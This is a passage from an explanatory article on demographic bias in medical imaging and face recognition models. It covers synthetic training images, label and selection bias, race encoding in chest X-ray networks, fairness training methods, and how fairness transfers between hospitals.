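Ktena and colleagues at Google mainly tested a more ambitious method, generating extra training images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They trained the generator on real scans, including scans without a diagnosis. They then used it to create images of each disease, in some experiments with equal numbers of men and women, and trained the diagnostic model on real and synthetic images together.

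The team used 201,055 chest X-rays from Stanford and tested the diagnostic model on five conditions. On NIH images, which the model had not trained on, the average AUC rose by 5.2% and the gap in AUC between men and women shrank by 44.6%. On Stanford images, the gap between racial groups shrank by 31.7%. The NIH collection has no race labels, so the team could not test whether that gain would carry over to another hospital. These are relative changes, and the sex gap may have been small already, as it was in most of the collections that Lotfinia and colleagues tested.

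The skin experiment tested rarity more directly by limiting the training set to at most 100 images of one sex. Adding synthetic images raised the model's sensitivity to three skin cancers by 27.3% for patients like those in the training set and by 63.5% for patients in Australia. But the generator had also learned from Australian photographs without diagnoses, which may account for part of the larger gain. Simpler methods can sometimes work nearly as well. On tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, synthetic images combined with random colour changes improved accuracy by 48.5% over a basic model, but by only 3.2% over a model that used the colour changes alone. The team does not propose synthetic images as a substitute for collecting representative data.

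A larger project, *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, produced 565,154 synthetic chest X-rays from Boston reports. For each report, the researchers requested images for every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. They then compared ways of using the synthetic images. The table shows AUCs for models that all used the same 66,000 real Boston images.

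| Training | Boston test images | NIH test images |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Real and synthetic images mixed | 0.770 | 0.696 |
| Synthetic images first, then real ones | 0.798 | 0.726 |

Training on synthetic images first also reduced the gap in underdiagnosis between groups by 19.3%, leaving about four-fifths of it. The gains may come as much from the number of extra images as from their balance. Separating these effects would require an equally large synthetic set with the hospital's original mix of patients.

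The generator was also trained on images of few real Asian patients. It produced 97,903 acceptable images for this group, 40 times the number of real ones, but it can't reproduce variation that the real images lack. The researchers discarded any image whose race a separate classifier did not recognize, which may have favoured images that look typical of a group. If doctors' reports contain wrong diagnoses, the synthetic images will repeat them. In *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026) later adapted an existing generator by retraining only a small number of additional settings, which takes less computation.

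Synthetic faces are also difficult to use because training a face matcher requires several pictures of each invented person, with different poses and lighting but recognizably the same face. *Zero-shot racially balanced dataset generation using an existing biased StyleGAN2* (2023) describes an attempt to produce a balanced set with a biased generator. If a generator was trained on few African faces, the African faces it produces may look more alike than real ones do, and a matcher trained on them would have the original problem again.

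Buyers of face recognition software can rarely check whether a vendor has tried any of these remedies. The Federation of American Scientists notes that companies generally keep their training sets secret, and that some, such as Google and Meta, have used more than 100 million photographs from their own users. NIST tests the finished products. Klare told the Federation that NIST's results had helped his company find and reduce some racial differences, but outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from new training data.

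## Diagnostic labels and earlier inequality in care

A diagnostic model can match every label in its data and still miss more disease in one group than in another. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have pneumonia, and doctors recorded it in 90 of the first group and 70 of the second. A model that reproduces the doctors' records exactly will have a measured sensitivity of 100% in both groups. Its true sensitivity is 90% in the first group and 70% in the second, and no test against those records can reveal the gap. Adding more patients from the second group won't close the gap if the same doctors diagnose them.

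Face recognition has less of this problem because its labels are identities. The usual mistakes are clerical, such as a photograph filed under the wrong name or two records for one person. Such mistakes may explain the odd Somali result in NIST's 2019 test. They can be more common in some countries' records, but anyone with the right documents can correct them. In medicine, a mistaken diagnosis may be the only evidence of what the patient had.

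### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) sets out the possible causes of dataset bias in a diagram. A patient has a condition that no one can observe directly. It produces signs in the scan (X_Z) and leads, through a doctor or a test, to a label (Y). The scan also contains features that reveal the patient's group (X_A). The dataset is unbiased if these features don't help predict the label once the signs of disease are known: P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z). This fails if group membership affects how common the disease is, how it looks, or how people label it. Jones and colleagues call these prevalence, presentation and annotation disparities.

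Their example of a prevalence disparity involves a model that predicts biopsy results from photographs of skin lesions. Patients enter the dataset only if they can get to a dermatology clinic. If access differs by race, the share of lesions that are malignant may differ between racial groups in the data even if it doesn't in the population. The signs of cancer are the same in every group, so developers can correct the disparity by reweighting the data or collecting more.

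Reweighting doesn't correct a presentation disparity. Suppose doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound later than doctors elsewhere, so the same disease looks more advanced in that region's scans. The dataset then has few images of early disease from that region, and training the network on the late scans more often won't add any. Jones and colleagues know of no general remedy except collecting better data.

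An annotation disparity would arise, for example, if software that labels chest X-rays from radiologists' reports handled English better than Spanish. Collecting more X-rays with Spanish reports would only add more bad labels, so someone would have to relabel the images by one consistent standard.

The data alone can't show which of these has happened, and much of the dispute over the underdiagnosis study stems from this problem. Choosing a remedy therefore requires knowing how the hospital refers and diagnoses patients.

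A model should reflect some disparities between groups. Alzheimer's disease is more common in old people, and a model that ignored signs of age in a brain scan would be worse at predicting it. Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased clinic and asking whether the difference would still exist there. This test works well for Alzheimer's but less well for a disease that is more common among poor people because of years of bad care. That difference is unjust but real, and a model that ignored it might miss more cases among poor people.

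### Labels from written reports

The CheXpert labeller, a program widely used to extract chest X-ray labels from radiologists' reports, searches each report for phrases that name a finding. It then uses grammatical rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. For example, it labels "no evidence of pneumothorax" as negative and "cannot exclude pneumonia" as uncertain.

*Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024) compared four such tools with three radiologists who read the same reports. The CheXpert labeller got 90.2% of labels right on 692 Boston reports and 92.6% on 3,665 from Indiana University. Each report has 14 labels, so the labeller made about 1.4 errors per Boston report and 1.0 per Indiana report. Most findings are absent from most reports, so a program can reach a high accuracy while doing badly on the findings that are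 present. GPT-4 scored slightly higher, at 91.6% and 94.3%, but on a smaller set of labels.

The tools made more mistakes on older patients. Three of the four had their highest error rates in patients over 80, at an average of 15.8%. GPT-4's error rate peaked at 8.3% in patients aged 60 to 80. Older patients probably have more findings in their reports, which gives the tools more chances to make mistakes. Some of the large age gaps in chest X-ray studies may therefore come from errors in the labels.

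These figures count only the software's mistakes in reading the text. If the radiologist who wrote the report missed a tumour, a tool that correctly extracts "no tumour" is still scored as correct. Hegde, Ninan and colleagues (2025), who evaluated commercial tools on children's reports in *Can Modern NLP Systems Reliably Annotate Chest Radiography Exams?*, say that even tests of the reading step are scarce.

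*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists' uncertainty in CheXpert did not fall disproportionately on any group, and concluded that label noise is probably not a major cause of the gaps between groups. This matters because many studies count uncertain cases as negative, which would hurt a group whose reports contained more doubt. But a radiologist who overlooks a disease doesn't record any uncertainty about it, so equal uncertainty is poor evidence of equal accuracy.

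### Mislabelling one group on purpose

Researchers can measure how biased labels affect a model by corrupting some of the labels in a set they trust. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) did this with about 192,000 mammograms in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*. Their model classified breasts as dense or non-dense. They grouped the images by scanner make, and a network could tell the three makes apart perfectly. For one make at a time, they selected 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories and relabelled their images as non-dense.

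They then set the cut-off to give a 10% false positive rate on a validation set, once with correct labels and once with labels corrupted in the same way. The table shows the share of truly dense breasts in the mislabelled group that the model flagged.

| Mislabelled group | Share of images | No mislabelling | Correct validation labels | Corrupted validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |
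| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |

Most of the collapse in the Hologic group came from a higher cut-off for flagging an image as dense. After the relabelling, about 19% of all the images labelled non-dense were actually dense. Each one that the model correctly flagged counted as a false positive in the validation set. To keep false positives at 10%, the cut-off had to rise until about half of these mislabelled images fell below it, along with about half of the similar images that were correctly labelled.

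Correct validation labels fixed nearly all of this for Hologic but did little for the two smaller groups. The network could recognize Fujifilm images, so it apparently learned to associate the wrong labels with that make. The other 97% of images largely determined the cut-off. The same could happen to a racial minority, since chest X-ray models can recognize race. A hospital that checks its cut-off against a few hundred expert labels might then protect most of its patients but still miss more disease in the minority.

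The experiment tested only one rate of mislabelling, in one direction, and did not compare demographic groups. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) studied differences between age groups in models that outline structures in scans. Training on biased labels widened the gap between age groups by 66%, from 0.040 to 0.066. The 0.040 gap existed without the biased labels, and balancing the training set for difficult cases did not remove it.

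### Patients who never get a label

Many patients have no label because a doctor decided not to test them. A mole gets a laboratory diagnosis only if someone cuts it out. If a doctor wrongly judges it harmless, it will either be missing from the dataset or appear there as benign. Access to scans is also unequal. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that Black and Hispanic emergency patients in the United States sometimes get less advanced imaging than others with similar symptoms. The patients from these groups who do get a scan may then be sicker than average, leaving few of their milder cases in the training data.

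In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) use electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to show that selection can even reverse what a model learns. Some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG, and doctors test patients whose ECGs are normal mainly when they have another reason for concern, such as the patient's symptoms.

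Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG and 50 of them have hidden disease. Doctors test 40 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950. Another 1,000 patients have an abnormal ECG, and 200 of them are sick. Doctors test 90% of both the sick and the healthy patients in this group. Among the tested patients, about 30% of those with a normal ECG are sick (40 of 135), compared with 20% of those with an abnormal one. A model trained on these patients will predict a higher risk for a normal ECG than for an abnormal one. But among the untested patients, about 1% of those with a normal ECG are sick, compared with 20% of those with an abnormal one.

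Schubert and colleagues found this pattern in real patients. They trained three models on people who had been tested for blocked heart arteries with a catheter. The models predicted who would then get a stent or bypass surgery, with AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. For untested patients, the researchers compared the predictions with major cardiac events over the next 30 days, and the AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing. Such events are an imperfect sign of missed disease, and the study did not compare racial groups. But if doctors test one group less often than another, the distortion will probably differ between the groups.

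Choosing a different target avoided most of the problem. Models trained to predict types of heart attack that are visible on an ECG had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709 in the untested patients. A model trained to predict unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.310.

### Knee X-rays and reported pain

A correctly applied label can also be unfair if the medical standard behind it leaves something out. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black Americans report more knee pain than other Americans with the same grade. The extra pain might come from factors outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside it that the scale doesn't measure.

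In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by training a network to predict patients' pain instead of the radiologist's grade. They used knee X-rays from 4,172 Americans who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Each knee had a pain score from 0 (worst) to 100, based on a questionnaire. The researchers trained the network on X-rays from 2,877 patients to predict this score. They also trained it to predict the radiologists' gradings, to steer it towards medically meaningful features. They tested it on the other 1,295 patients, 16% of whom were Black.

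In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologist's grade reduced the gap by 9%, to 9.7 points. Adjusting for the network's prediction instead reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points, with a margin of error from 33% to 56% for the percentage reduction. The network's prediction also accounted for 32% of the pain gap between lower-income patients and others, compared with 16% for the grade.

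The result suggests that X-rays show painful damage that the standard grade does not capture, and that Black patients have more of it. This could affect who is offered surgery. In a simulation that counted the same number of knees as severe under both measures, using the network's score instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees eligible for replacement from 11% to 22%. The researchers did not follow anyone through surgery, so it is unknown whether the additional patients would benefit.

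The network might have narrowed the gap partly by recognizing race and predicting more pain for Black patients. Pierson's team showed that its score still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education. The score is therefore more than a stand-in for race, but race could still account for some of the 43%. In a more informative experiment, they removed every Black patient from the training set, so the network could not learn that Black patients report more pain. It still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, or roughly 21%. Networks trained on diverse sets of the same size averaged 4.9 times as much as the grade. The difference may come from kinds of damage that are rare in non-Black patients, from recognizing race, or from both.

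Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, object that Pierson's team assumed the pain came from inside the knee without giving a causal explanation. No one knows which features of the X-ray the network used. Pierson's study also treats questionnaire answers as a true measure of pain, though *Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis and Knee Pain* notes that mood, expectations and social surroundings all affect how people respond to pain. The latter paper found the standard grade strongly associated with pain across five racial and ethnic populations, so the grade is still useful.

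Other work gives similar reasons for caution about using pain as a target. *The effect of depressive symptoms* found that knee pain was a poorer guide to osteoarthritis in people with depressive symptoms. In *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers*, X-ray features identified people with knee pain more accurately once the researchers excluded those with widespread pain. Pierson's network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, while the grade explained 10%.

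These are good reasons not to base one person's treatment on the score alone, but they are weaker objections to the finding about groups. Pain unrelated to the knee mostly adds noise to the target, which would make the network worse at predicting pain and wouldn't easily explain why it narrowed the racial gap.

### Relabelling, expert panels and outcomes

Relabelling by radiologists removes the software's mistakes but is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to need fewer expert labels. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* combined 500 expert-labelled chest X-rays with unlabelled ones by estimating the missing labels. This reduced the variance of the estimated gap in sensitivity between men and women by 60.9%, about as much as increasing the number of expert labels from 500 to 1,280 would. The analysis then found a possible sex difference in sensitivity for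 detecting an enlarged heart.

Letting a model supply missing labels can also mislead. *False Confidence* (2026) examined a collection of neck MRI scans in which experts had outlined some of the images and a model trained on those outlines had outlined the rest. A new model trained on the same expert outlines tended to produce outlines closer to the older model's than to the experts'. Scoring it against the machine-made outlines overstated its accuracy by about 8 points on a 100-point scale of overlap. It also made scores within each group artificially uniform, which can make a trivial difference between groups statistically significant. Scored against the experts' outlines, the model was fair by sex, race and age. The study recommends that datasets mark which labels came from a machine.

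A panel of experts can correct one radiologist's mistakes, but it can't correct for something left out of the standard they all use. A larger panel carefully applying the Kellgren–Lawrence grade would still have missed whatever the knee network detected. This is the best argument for training on patients' outcomes or their own reports instead of on expert labels like this grade.

Outcomes that depend on access to care can also reflect inequality. Grote and Keeling cite a study of software for allocating health resources, which found that using health costs as the measure could put Black patients at a disadvantage. Using surgery as a model's target has the same weakness. In the knee data, Black patients had more pain than other patients but lower odds of having had a knee operation, so a model trained to predict surgery would probably have underestimated their need.

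## What models learn about race and sex, and attempts to train it out

A diagnostic model that receives only a scan can detect a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race from the image alone. For Black patients, the AUC was 0.94 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, and 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images. It was 0.96 on chest CT scans, 0.87 and 0.90 on CT scans from other sources, and 0.81 on mammograms.

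Yang and colleagues, who tested CheXzero, asked three radiologists to judge the sex, age and race of patients from 480 Boston X-rays, which radiologists generally believe they can't do. The radiologists' judgments were less accurate than predictions made from CheXzero's internal features. However, the radiologists had no practice at the task and might have improved with training.

### What reveals race in a scan

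Gichoya and colleagues tested the obvious explanations for how the networks recognized race from X-rays, and none accounted for it well. A model that predicted race from body mass index had an AUC of only 0.55, and models that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65 at most. The networks recognized race almost as well when the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the X-ray to hide bone, and when the X-ray showed no disease. Disease may still contribute, because the AUC fell to 0.75 after training on a set with equal disease distributions across races.

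Degrading the images didn't remove the information either. One filter left only fine texture, and the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays, but networks trained on them still recognized race. A ninth of the image was usually about as useful as the whole, and the networks did better than chance even on images of 4 by 4 pixels. X-ray settings may explain part of this, but the networks also succeeded on images from a single hospital and machine, and no one has identified what they detect.

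This ability varies by type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race much less well, and worse still at other institutions. To predict race, the networks apparently relied on other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups. Gichoya and colleagues also cite a study of 1,296 chest X-rays by Jabbour and colleagues, in which the AUC for race was only 0.66. Even the upper end of its margin of error (0.54 to 0.79) is well below Gichoya and colleagues' own results.

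### Encoding race and using it

These networks were trained to recognize race, but a network trained only to find disease might learn to recognize it too, which would be more worrying. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues tested this in *Reading Race* (2021), an early version of the same study. They trained a network to detect disease on chest X-rays, froze it, and replaced its final layer with a new one trained to predict race. The resulting network identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86.

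In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues explain why this result doesn't show that the network used race to diagnose. Suppose the network reduces each X-ray to two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its disease score is x₁ + x₂, while x₁ − x₂ reveals race. Patients with the values (3, 1) and (1, 3) get the same disease score, 4, although a new final layer could tell their races apart. In this example, the network contains information about race that doesn't affect the diagnosis.

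They repeated the test on Stanford X-rays with networks that could not have learned to use race.

| What the network had been trained on | AUC for recognizing Black patients |
|---|---|
| Disease, in patients of all three racial groups | 0.78 |
| Disease, in white patients only | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random settings) | 0.67 |

Features from a network trained only on everyday photographs predicted race as well as features from the disease models did. That network could not have learned to associate race with disease, so the test provides little evidence about what a disease model has learned.

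Glocker and colleagues then trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. Race could be predicted much more accurately from this network's features than from the original model's, with an average AUC about 0.17 higher. If race helped with diagnosis, this extra information might have improved the disease predictions, but their AUCs stayed within 0.01 of the original model's.

The researchers also drew new test sets in which the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same rates of disease. In the original Boston test set, the model wrongly gave a "No Finding" result to 25% of Black patients with an abnormality and 19% of white patients with one. In the new set, the figures were 21% and 20%. Differences in age and disease may therefore explain most of this gap, although the model still missed abnormalities in the original patients. At Stanford, a gap in detecting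 pleural effusion remained after resampling, with a sensitivity of 72% for Black patients and 78% for white patients. Resampling also relies on the recorded diagnoses, so it can't correct for disease that doctors overlooked.

In a later study, *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing this information from six networks' embeddings of 230,697 Boston X-rays. For a characteristic such as sex, they estimated the average difference between the embeddings of men and women and subtracted it. They then trained a simple classifier to detect disease from what was left.

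| Characteristic | AUC for reading it from the embedding | Loss of diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The classifiers barely used sex or race. They relied more on heart failure, even though it was harder to detect than either. Removing race only reduced the racial gap in AUC from 0.071 to 0.070. Some of that gap is probably noise, because it is the difference between the best and worst of four groups for each finding, and some of the groups are small. Averaged over findings, the groups' AUCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767.

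This evidence applies to simple classifiers that add up weighted features of a frozen network. After the subtraction, a more flexible model could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. If developers retrained the whole network, their product might use information that these classifiers could not.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on Boston X-rays, using different methods and settings. Models whose features revealed more about patients' groups tended to have larger gaps between those groups in how often they missed disease. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the "No Finding" task, 0.71 for race in pleural effusion and 0.59 for sex in collapsed lung. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes routinely checking for this kind of correlation.

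A correlation across models doesn't prove that the encoding causes the gap, since a change in training can affect both. This may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Kim and colleagues removed race from finished networks, while the 2024 study compared networks that had learned different features from the start. For now, a model that encodes race is worth checking carefully for unequal error rates, but the encoding alone is poor evidence of bias. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) argues that encoding can even help if it stops a model from inheriting biases in the categories doctors use.

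### Finding shortcuts before training

A model can use race as a shortcut only if the image reveals race and race helps predict the label in the training data. The same is true of any other characteristic, including the make of camera. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed to measure both conditions before anyone trains a diagnostic model. "Detectability" is how well a model can read the characteristic from the image, and "utility" is how strongly the characteristic is linked to the diagnosis.

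They applied it to a public collection of 25,331 skin images labelled as malignant or benign.

| Characteristic | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's height in pixels can identify the camera or clinic it came from, but has nothing to do with cancer. The researchers resized every image before the audit, but traces of the original size remained. They estimated that, in the worst case, a model relying fully on a shortcut this strong could lose about 0.2 in AUC when the shortcut stopped working. The audit doesn't show that any particular model would use the shortcut.

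The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a dataset that combined images from a cancer clinic, where staff often put a ruler beside a lesion, with images from a general dermatology clinic. A model trained on these images could learn to associate rulers with cancer. In another case, a model produced 40% more false positives on lesions that clinicians had marked on the skin.

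Such a shortcut can create a gap between groups even if race has no utility. Drenkow and colleagues also audited medical records from Johns Hopkins for a model that detects stigmatizing language. For two of the three tasks, medical specialty had higher utility than race or sex. But about 95% of the pediatric patients were Black and all the obstetric patients were women, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat these groups differently, and an audit limited to race and sex would miss the cause.

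### Why strangers' faces score higher in some groups

Face matchers are supposed to encode appearance. Features that vary with sex, age and ancestry also help tell individuals apart, so removing all of them would discard information about identity. False matches become more common when features shared by members of a group take up too much of the embedding.

If every embedding is scaled to length 1, the cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is a · b. For two strangers chosen independently from the same group, the average score is μ · μ, the squared length of the group's average embedding μ. μ is longer when the group's embeddings point in similar directions, because embeddings that point in many directions largely cancel out.

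Suppose μ has length 0.2 in one group and 0.3 in another. Strangers' scores then average 0.04 in the first group and 0.09 in the second. If the scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 0.05, the second average is one standard deviation higher. If they also follow a bell curve, as in the earlier example, false matches are about 43 times as common in the second group at a threshold four standard deviations above the first group's average. Scores for true matches can be the same in both groups, so one group can have many more false matches without having fewer missed matches.

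Bhatta and colleagues found a smaller shift, of 0.51 standard deviations, between Black men's and Black women's scores. At a threshold equally far above the men's average, that shift would make false matches nearly eight times as common among the women.

### Changing the training objective

Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all images, so larger groups have more influence on the result. If L_g is the average error on group g, and n_g of the N images show that group, the overall average is the sum of (n_g/N) × L_g over all groups. If a dataset has 900 images of white patients with an average error of 0.2 and 100 of Black patients with an average error of 0.5, the overall error is 0.23. Halving the error for Black patients would reduce the overall error by 0.025, and cutting the error for white patients by a seventh would reduce it slightly more.

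Reweighting multiplies the error on each image by N/(G × n_g), where G is the number of groups. In the example, each white patient's image gets a weight of 0.56 and each Black patient's image a weight of 5. The overall error becomes the average of 0.2 and 0.5, or 0.35, and halving the error for Black patients now reduces the overall error by 0.125. Oversampling has much the same effect.

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, instead minimizes the error of the group with the highest error. It solves min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ), where L_g is the error for group g and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The training program gives each group a weight q_g. After each step, it multiplies q_g by exp(η × L_g), where η controls how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If both groups in the example start at 0.5 and η is 1, the weight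 on Black patients rises to 0.57 after one step. It keeps rising until their error is no longer the highest.

A large network can undermine this method by memorizing the training images. Training error then falls to almost zero in every group, leaving almost no differences to guide the weighting, and the gap reappears on new patients. Developers can limit memorization by stopping training early or penalizing extreme parameter values. If one group's diagnoses contain more mistakes, its error will stay high, and the method will put ever more weight on images with the wrong labels.

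Adversarial training is meant to remove group information, such as race, from the features a model uses for diagnosis. A second small network is trained to predict the patient's group from those features. The main network is trained to minimize L_disease − λ × L_group, where L_disease is its own diagnostic error, L_group is the second network's error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This loss falls when the main network diagnoses correctly and when the second network guesses wrongly. If training succeeds, the features can still be used to predict disease but not race.

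Training a model to hide group membership can also remove useful information. If a disease is twice as common in one group, features that reveal the disease will also reveal something about the group. A variant called CDANN therefore hides group membership only among patients with the same diagnosis. It still assumes that the disease looks the same in every group, which isn't true if, for example, doctors in one region detect it late.

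In face recognition, developers can replace the margin m in ArcFace's formula, s·cos(θ + m), with a group-specific margin m_g, which gives some groups a stricter training target. At an angle θ of 60 degrees, a margin of 0.5 radians gives a cosine of 0.02, and a margin of 0.6 gives −0.08. With the larger margin, the network has to bring the photograph closer to the right person to reach the same score, so it learns finer differences within that group.

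Choosing the margins is difficult. *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* fixed the margin for white faces and used a second program to adjust the margins for the other groups during training. It reported more even accuracy across four racial groups. Separate accuracy scores for each group can hide differences in false matches at a shared threshold, so this is weaker evidence than a NIST-style test would provide.

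A network's design also affects how unequal its errors are. In 2023, Samuel Dooley and colleagues used an automated search of designs and training settings to find face recognition networks that were both accurate and similar in their errors on men and women. On two collections of celebrity photographs, the networks they found did better on both counts than existing designs, including those trained with bias-reduction methods. Developers may therefore get better results by considering bias when they choose a design than by choosing the most accurate design and trying to correct its bias afterward. But the study mainly measured whether the closest match was the right person, and its results may not apply to false matches at a strict threshold.

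### Few gains over ordinary training

Most of these methods look better in the papers that introduce them than in independent comparisons. MEDFAIR, a benchmark that Yongshuo Zong and colleagues published in 2023, compared eleven training methods on several kinds of medical image. The methods designed for fairness did not significantly improve on ordinary training, whether the test data came from the same source as the training data or from elsewhere. The rule for choosing which trained model to keep had a larger effect. Developers usually keep the one with the best overall accuracy, which may not be the best for the group with the most errors.

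Some methods equalise error rates by making the model worse, which researchers call levelling down. Suppose a model detects 90% of disease in one group and 80% in another, and a fairness method lowers both to 75%. With 100 sick patients in each group, the original model misses 30 people and the adjusted one misses 50, with no benefit to either group.

In 2022, *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, by Haoran Zhang and colleagues, compared fairness methods for chest X-ray models. The methods that achieved equal results did so by worsening performance for every group, and those that aimed to help the worst-off group did no better than simply balancing the data. The same year, Dominik Zietlow and colleagues found that fairness methods also lowered performance for all groups in programs that classify attributes of faces, with the largest drops in the groups that had been doing best.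 They proposed creating extra training examples for the disadvantaged group, which improved its results.

Levelling down is common but not inevitable. In the 2024 study, ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had miss rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and adversarial training produced models that closed the gap with a similar overall AUC. A similar AUC is some evidence against levelling down, but sensitivity at a particular cut-off can still fall in every group. Readers can't check for this in papers that report only the gap and the overall AUC.

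Equalizing error rates can also make calibration less equal, which AUC doesn't measure. A model is calibrated if, among patients it gives a 30% risk, about 30% have the disease. When a disease is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect model generally can't be calibrated in both groups and also have equal error rates. In the "No Finding" task, Yang and colleagues found that models with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration. The correlation was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. When calibration differs between groups, a doctor who reads the score as a risk might be misled more often about one of them.

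### Equalizing certainty

A recent method is meant to equalize how clearly a model separates the right diagnosis from the wrong ones. Zhang, Dunn and colleagues (2025) applied it in *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification* to models that compare an image with written descriptions. For each training image, they take its similarity to the correct description and subtract its similarity to the closest wrong one. A score near zero means the model barely distinguishes the two descriptions.

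They then compare the distribution of these scores in every pair of subgroups, such as women under 40 and men over 60. The comparison uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For groups A and B,

MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b)

Here k is close to 1 for two similar scores and close to 0 for very different ones. If the two groups' scores have the same distribution, scores are as similar between groups as within them, and MMD² is zero. Training minimizes the model's ordinary error plus λ times the average MMD² over all pairs of groups. The method needs patients' age, sex or race only during training, so a hospital using the model doesn't have to supply them.

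On a collection of 10,015 skin images, the method cut the gap in sensitivity between subgroups from 50 percentage points to 26 and raised the AUC from 0.94 to 0.97. For glaucoma, the gap fell from 41 points to 31 and the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.72. The higher AUCs suggest that the method did not narrow the gaps only by making results worse for the better-served subgroups. Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026) still describes the remaining 26-point gap as a significant clinical risk.

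The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The skin test split 1,989 images into six subgroups by age and sex, and some subgroups, particularly the younger ones, may have included few cancers. It did not compare skin tones. The goal of equalizing scores across groups is also open to doubt. If disease is harder to see in one group, that group's scores should be less certain, and the easiest way to equalize the scores might be to make the model less certain about everyone else.

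Other recent papers disagree about the best approach. In *Hyperbolic Relational Prompts for Intersectional Fairness in Medical VLMs*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that broadly aligning distributions is too crude for patients who belong to several disadvantaged groups. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) found that reweighting worked better than an explicit fairness penalty when some groups were very small. *FairMed-VLM* combines several techniques and reports that average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 73.1% to 78.3%, while the demographic parity gap fell from 14.2% to 6.2%.

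Demographic parity is a poor target for most diagnoses because it requires a model to flag the same share of patients in every group. If 10% of one group and 20% of another have glaucoma, a perfect model would have a parity gap of 10 points. A smaller gap could mean more missed disease in the second group or more false alarms in the first.

### Fairness at another hospital

Even a method that works at one hospital may fail at another. The 2024 study tested its Boston models on X-rays from five other collections. Models with a higher AUC in Boston tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient group, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in another 3 the relationship was weakly positive.

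One model trained at Stanford wrongly cleared sick men and sick women at almost the same rate there. On Boston X-rays, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Training for equal error rates at Stanford could not have prevented this gap, because the rates there were already almost equal.

The researchers then tested how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose a model. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, disease and patient group, models whose features contained the least information about patients' groups had smaller gaps on average than models chosen for having the smallest gap at the original hospital. Among the training methods, adversarial removal did best. A plausible reason is that the link between race and disease in one hospital's data reflects who goes there, so a model that relies on it will make mistakes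 where the link is different.

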